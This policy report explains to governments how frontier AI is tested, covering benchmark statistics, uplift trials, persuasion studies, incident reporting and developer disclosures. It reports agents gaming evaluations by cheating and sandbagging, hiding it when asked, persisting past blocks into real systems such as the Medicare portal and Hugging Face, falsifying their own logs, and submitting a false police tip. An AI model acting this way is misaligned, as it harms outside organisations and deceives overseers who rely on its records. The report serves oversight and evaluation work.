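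By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. Neither side necessarily made a mistake, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which it did well, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results and included two non-public sets of tasks. An independent tester is therefore useful even if the developer reports every number accurately.

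### Whether different testers get the same answer

In July 2025, the European Commission and institutes from eight countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, held a third joint exercise to align how they test AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The institutes had reason to want a common method because small choices in the set-up can change a score. CAISI, for example, tends to get lower scores than other testers when it runs models on a well-known software benchmark, and thinks the likely causes are differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets.

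Conclusions can agree even when scores differ. Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills match those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, so the two institutes agree fairly well on GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek is not directly comparable, because it also covers reasoning, science and mathematics. Ministers comparing such estimates should check which skills each one covers.

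Later that summer the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so on 20. The joint test let the institutes share the cost and agree on one published result. But it is weaker evidence of agreement than two separate tests would be, because any mistake in the shared set-up would affect both institutes' findings.

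### What six successes in ten attempts means

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, so the best single estimate of its success rate is 60%. With so few attempts, luck matters a great deal. The standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/10) ≈ 0.155,

or about 15 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 31% to 83%.

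Suppose a government had decided to act on any model with a success rate above 50%. Six successes in ten attempts would not show that a model exceeded that threshold, because a model with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed six or more times in 38% of such tests. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%, and its lower end would be just above the threshold. Making ten times as many attempts only reduces the interval to about a third of its width.

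It is also uncertain whether the newer version, which succeeded 6 times in 10, was better than the earlier one, which succeeded 3 times in 10. If chance alone had distributed the nine successes over the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. Its success on "Cooling Tower" is a further reason to think that it had improved.

Giving a model more computing power can change its success rate, whereas repeating the test only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished this range with a budget below 30 million. If AISI had set the limit at 10 million, the same model would probably have scored 0 out of 10, and more attempts would only have increased confidence in the wrong result. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50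 million tokens also lengthened the cyber tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take an expert about 2 hours to tasks that take about 14.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. It also reports that the average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10. That is cheap for an attacker, but testing a model on 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, and harder tasks need larger budgets. AISI now tests at several budgets and looks for the point where extra tokens stop helping. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats that score as a minimum.

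### Why a pass shows less than a fail

A model fails a safety test when testers find a dangerous ability or get past its safeguards, and passes otherwise. A confirmed failure shows that the model can do the dangerous thing under at least one set of conditions. A pass is less informative because the testers may have used a weak scaffold, chosen the wrong tasks or stopped too soon.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time. Testers who make ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing all ten fail, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender might notice the first few attempts, which would lower the attacker's chance, but ten failures in a laboratory are still weak evidence that an attacker would fail.

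A fail can also be wrong, because a model that cheats without being caught appears to have a skill that it may lack. Models sometimes cheat by, for instance, searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

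AISI reads the records of its test runs by hand before it publishes capability results, and uses another AI model to search them for suspicious actions. CAISI built a similar tool to search its past evaluations. Reading the records can also show that a score is too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test records and found problems including models that refused the task and tools that did not work properly.

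### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It might also perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and can do so subtly. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no model reasoning about deliberate failure, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently.

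That result is mildly reassuring, but the search relied mainly on what models wrote while they worked, and models may not write down everything that affects their behaviour. AISI has also tried using small classifiers to detect signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because deliberate failure is hard to tell from an honest mistake.

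Developers face the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It says readers should consider the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to make. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite measures to prevent this. Realism can also be dangerous. In July, AISI gave agents open internet access during a cyber test and turned off the developers' filters to measure the agents' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

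AISI could not tell to what extent the agents had mistaken the real world for part of the exercise. So a model may also behave worse than it otherwise would because it recognises a test or wrongly assumes it is in one. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring and more checks that a task has a legitimate solution.

### Short access, partial access and easy tests

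When institutes have only partial access to a model, extra effort cannot always make up for it. AISI often cannot retrain a model through the developer's systems, whereas a determined attacker could retrain an open-weight model. It did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of part of its study of cheating. The institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's parameters, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They based their overall estimate of its cyber skill on a single benchmark and gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

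Testers are also short of time, because good tests are getting longer while companies release models more often, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains. AISI has responded with a program that stops repeating a task once the result is clear and uses the saved effort on uncertain tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* describes trials on a typical evaluation of 200 tasks with ten attempts each. The program removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts and still supported the same overall conclusions. It stops less readily when a weak model might have rare successes, which is sensible because testers need to find rare successes at dangerous tasks. The savings will probably be smaller for a cyber range, where testers may make only ten attempts.

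Tests also become too easy. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's ability ended. The longest task would take an expert only 12 hours. AISI now limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which lowers scores enough to keep comparing models. AISI says this understates what the models can do. The limit makes sense for measuring trends, but a minister who read the capped score as the model's full ability would underestimate the danger.

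With the cap in place, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. By July, Kimi K3 and four publicly released closed-weight models had finished "The Last Ones". AISI is building harder ranges with active defenders, which should also show whether these skills work when people are defending the network.

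## Controlled trials with people

In AISI's tests, the best models outscored people with PhDs on questions about failed biology experiments. The tests did not measure how much a model would help an untrained person, who might ask the wrong questions, miss a wrong answer, or understand the advice and still do the work badly. They might also have managed without the model, for instance by watching videos. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who use a model with similar people who do not.

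### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI, and the control group can use only other tools, usually the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the same time limit, and the researchers define success beforehand. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. It makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the AI.

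For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six were mainly about biology.

A trial's result depends heavily on what the control group may use. The developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned how to make a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. One group used its new Beam model and the other used Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the plans written with Beam scored lower. This comparison can help a company decide whether its release would add to an existing danger, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If every developer compared its model with the best one already available, each increase could look small even if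 the total increase was large. One researcher described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

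Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

The five tasks represented much of the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose their own methods and supplies. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

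| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced them. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the control group succeeded at that task, which is a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence, though, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

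Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

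The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have diagnosed a failed experiment from a photograph. But participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

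Novices gained much more in a trial run entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. A government that relied on the computer trial alone would probably overestimate how much the models of that time helped novices in practice.

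### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The difference between the groups on the main measure was 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is rough when there are so few successes. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got −9.9 to +6.9 points.

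At the top of the researchers' interval, AI would raise the completion rate for the core tasks from 6.6% to 13.5%, or about 69 more successes for every 1,000 novices who tried. The results are therefore compatible with AI doubling the number of novices who succeed, but also with AI making novices less successful. They are strong evidence against a very large effect, such as the rise from 18.8% to 40.4% that the researchers assumed when they planned the trial.

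The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out risk. Even if AI provided no uplift, any risk that existed before would remain, since five people completed the core tasks without AI.

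The trial could also overstate or understate how much AI would help in a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and carry out the whole process. But newer models, specialised biology software and more practised users could all increase the help that AI gives, so Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. The result also applies only to novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, but that a small improvement could matter more for them.

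The result changed some experts' minds, despite its wide interval. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put it at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The small fall seems reasonable for a trial that could not rule out a doubling, and it did not by itself show that the biology safeguards companies had adopted were unnecessary.

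### Trials of persuasion

Trials can be much larger when participants need only a computer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments by AISI and four universities, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade each person in the treatment group in a conversation averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the treatment group's final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

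The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. About 30% of the factual claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

With so many participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure effects of less than one point. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added only 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Extra training for persuasion mattered more, raising the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. A government that monitored only the largest models could therefore miss some of the most persuasive ones.

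The control group heard no argument, so these figures do not show how much AI adds to ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. Participants in the AISI experiments were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

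### Costs and limits

A well-run randomised trial gives the strongest evidence that AI caused a change in what people can do, but it is slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9m, or about $12,000 per participant, according to METR (2026), an independent evaluator whose researcher helped run it. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The results came out six months after the last session, and today's models are far more capable than the ones it tested. Repeating a trial on a new model requires new participants, unlike rerunning a benchmark. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it.

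For ethical reasons, researchers test students instead of real attackers and use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the virus it used is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Secrecy also limits the available evidence. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed did not expect to publish three of their 16 trials, for commercial or security reasons.

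Keeping AI away from a control group is also becoming harder. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's control group admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that search engines increasingly include AI. Participants also know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect their performance. The model can change during a trial too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update.

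Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on statistical tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, one-tenth of the 0.05 used in the laboratory trial. This would reduce false alarms, but a trial of the same size would miss more real effects, which may be the worse error when the subject is biological weapons. After a pilot study at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, researchers argued in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of trying to prove a single yes or no. Description can explain why a model helped, but a minister deciding on a safeguard also needs an estimate of how much it helped, with an uncertainty interval.

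### The case for running trials continuously

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model are still a good guide. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could recruit new participants continuously and have them use each new model as it came out. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8m, or around 4% of AISI's annual budget. METR thinks finding people who can run the trials is a greater obstacle than cost, which is a reason to keep a permanent team instead of assembling a new one each time.

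Repeating the trial with the same tasks would also help with the problem of small samples, because researchers could combine the results and narrow the interval. They would still need a new control group each time, because the internet and people's skills change. Forecasts are a poor substitute for repeated trials, since experts underestimated AI on difficult mathematics and overestimated it in this laboratory. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Testing those predictions would require another trial.

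*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers run these trials in partnership with government institutes, and before release where the danger is greatest. METR limits its proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, by strengthening safeguards if a later trial finds a large uplift. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release.

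## Incidents and the behaviour of systems in use

Researchers choose the conditions of tests and trials. To learn what AI systems do under other conditions, governments rely heavily on incidents, which are events in which a system causes harm or does something it was not authorised to do. Three of the most important incidents of 2026 involved systems that developers were using for their own research or testing, so they provide only indirect evidence about the products customers use.

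### Where the information comes from

Incident databases are the easiest source to consult. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors sort the submissions. The OECD's incident monitor searches news reports automatically. Both depend heavily on the press, so they will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss an agent that reads the wrong files without attracting attention.

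Developers hold the records of what their systems did, so they can report events that never reach the press. But a voluntary report contains only what the company has found and chosen to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

Investigations take longer but can establish a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Without an investigation, the cases might have looked like four separate attempts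 to escape.

Developers also have usage data, which can show how common incidents are relative to overall use. OpenAI needed such data to estimate the share of ChatGPT users in crisis.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked but kept trying, and eventually read non-public files and wrote some files to the server.

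Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September. The company took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it.

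The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff began handling it a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for taking too long and for using a public mailbox. The first complaint is stronger, since the mailbox existed for security warnings.

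Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes Ax Sharma of the company Manifold Security. Sharma argued that if a laboratory as well resourced as OpenAI cannot see in real time what its agent is doing to another organisation's system, other organisations should assume that they cannot either, unless they have dedicated monitoring.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with the forensic investigation. Albanese also set up a taskforce, referred the case to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. When Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, investigators were still checking whether it had affected other government systems.

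### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began on 11 July. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored, not to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

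OpenAI disclosed the break-in within about two weeks and let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data, for six days in total. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

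The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all this in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data also left out a small part of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record. The falsifications were small, but investigators of AI incidents depend on such records.

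OpenAI also decided what the investigation would cover. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own inquiry, so METR did not assess how well OpenAI had detected and handled the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say that they note any removal that was important to their conclusions.

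Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict that is harder to remove. A harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### The false police tip

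In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude models had, for example, run commands on a server, reached data that should have required permission or payment, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it difficult for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement.

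The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the organisations. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it came to a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

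Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives. Officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether a similar tip would also go to spam.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

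An incident proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens. Working out the rate also requires knowing how many times people used the system without trouble, and this number is usually unknown outside the company.

Suppose a government receives 40 reports about AI agents in one year and 80 in the next, while the number of tasks the agents carry out grows from 10 million to 30 million. The rate falls by a third, from 4 reports per million tasks to about 2.7, even though the doubled count makes the agents seem twice as dangerous.

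A change in reporting habits can reverse that conclusion. If people reported one incident in four in the first year but only one in eight in the second, the true totals were 160 and 640, and the rate rose from 16 to about 21 per million tasks. A government needs to know both how much people use the agents and what share of incidents they report. For some purposes the total matters more than the rate, since an agency responsible for handling incidents has to deal with all 640 even if the rate is low.

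Developers sometimes know the number of uses. Anthropic first searched for unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After that search missed a case from January, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one per 120 million. But in many of these transcripts, the model had little opportunity to do harm.

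The rate was far higher in AISI's cyber tests with open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%). None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. The AISI test figure is the most useful to a minister worried about hacking agents that have internet access and no safeguards. It is a poor guide to how an ordinary customer's assistant will behave.

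It is unclear what counts as one incident. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four runs, which Anthropic treats as a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700. The agents in that attack influenced one another, so a rate per agent would not predict much about an agent working alone.

### Duties to report incidents

Several governments have begun to require reports. The table compares the main duties on developers of frontier models with one proposal.

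| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model parameters; some kinds of deception by a model that raise catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
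| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, applies from January 2027 | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| OpenAI's request to Congress | Proposed | A model getting around security controls | Prompt written notice |

Britain has no such duty specific to frontier AI, and Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The laws in the table would probably have missed some of the cases described here. Nobody died, and the Medicare portal held no sensitive personal information. The Hugging Face case might meet California's test for deception, since agents tried to falsify their own records, but lawyers could argue about whether it raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI's proposal would cover both break-ins but probably not the false police tip, because in that case the model did not get around any security control.

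A low threshold for reporting incidents would bring in more near misses, in which something went wrong but luck or another safeguard prevented serious harm. Near misses are useful warnings, but too many trivial reports could make the important ones hard to find. A government could ask for prompt notice of serious cases and a periodic summary of the rest.

The deadlines would help less than they seem to because, as The Next Web points out, these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A 72-hour limit would have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia, but it would not have shortened the time it took to find the breach. It might even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Requiring companies to keep records and search them would address this more directly, though such a search can be large, as Anthropic's review of 481 million transcripts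 shows. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

Who receives the report also matters. A developer covered by California's law reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that does not ensure that the victim hears quickly. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police needed to know so that they could check their own systems.

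### Whether vivid cases distort policy

A government that makes policy after incidents may overreact to the ones that are easiest to picture. The tip in which an AI system invented a witness to a murder was alarming but did little damage. A gradual rise in bad medical advice could hurt far more people without making the news. Incidents can also strengthen the case for a policy that a government already wanted. Albanese had been calling for guardrails on AI before the Medicare case became public, and Information Age describes the case as giving his government more reason to legislate.

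Some failures are too rare to find except by observing systems in use. If an agent does something dangerous once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If customers run the agent 10 million times a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Use can also reveal failures that testers did not anticipate, since few would have thought to check whether a model would send false tips to the police.

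This is a strong argument for studying incidents, but it does not justify any particular law. A government can begin with measures that are cheap and easy to change. Within days of the Hugging Face case becoming public, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to be careful when deploying AI agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). More restrictive rules should usually wait until investigators have found the cause of an incident. A ban on the Claude models that reached the internet, for instance, would not have corrected the partner's faulty test set-up, although Anthropic also found that its models had been reckless. Once investigators understand a failure, testers can safely recreate its conditions and run the model hundreds of times to estimate how often the failure occurs.

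## What developers disclose, and who checks it

Companies run most of the tests on their own frontier models and decide how much of the results to publish. Governments assessing whether a new model is dangerous usually get the fullest account from its developer, which has a financial interest in selling it.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety framework only if the levels at which it promises to act are precise enough for someone else to tell when a model has reached them.

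A system card is a report a developer issues with a particular model. It gives test results for the model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour, and usually explains which of the framework's levels the developer thinks the model has reached. A risk report covers several models at once, including any that only the company's staff can use, and gives the developer's argument for a conclusion about the overall danger. Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026. The second, in August, was 186 pages long, and the company also wrote a more detailed private version.

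Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he concludes that Anthropic was revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, highlights one of them, an eleven-month gap in the automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. The disclosure counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so a government that relied on its previous documents would have had no reason to doubt the filters.

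### From sixteen answers to "very low" risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card in February 2026. In a risk report, the company concluded that this model, or any weaker one, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do research without people might, for example, speed up work on weapons or more powerful AI.

Anthropic's models scored close to the maximum on most of its tests of how much work they could do on their own, so the scores could not show that Opus 4.6 fell short of a human researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and therefore that the risk from automating any kind of research was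 very low.

At each step, Anthropic had to make a judgement that went beyond the test scores. It chose an entry-level researcher as the standard, decided that its employees could tell whether the model met it, and assumed that a model which fell short in AI research would not be dangerous in other fields. Sixteen people is also a very small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all had answered "no", up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

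In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced any researchers.

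METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence suggests the release turned out well, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model.

### A public estimate and a private one

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched the central estimate,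 but "about 2" would have told readers more.

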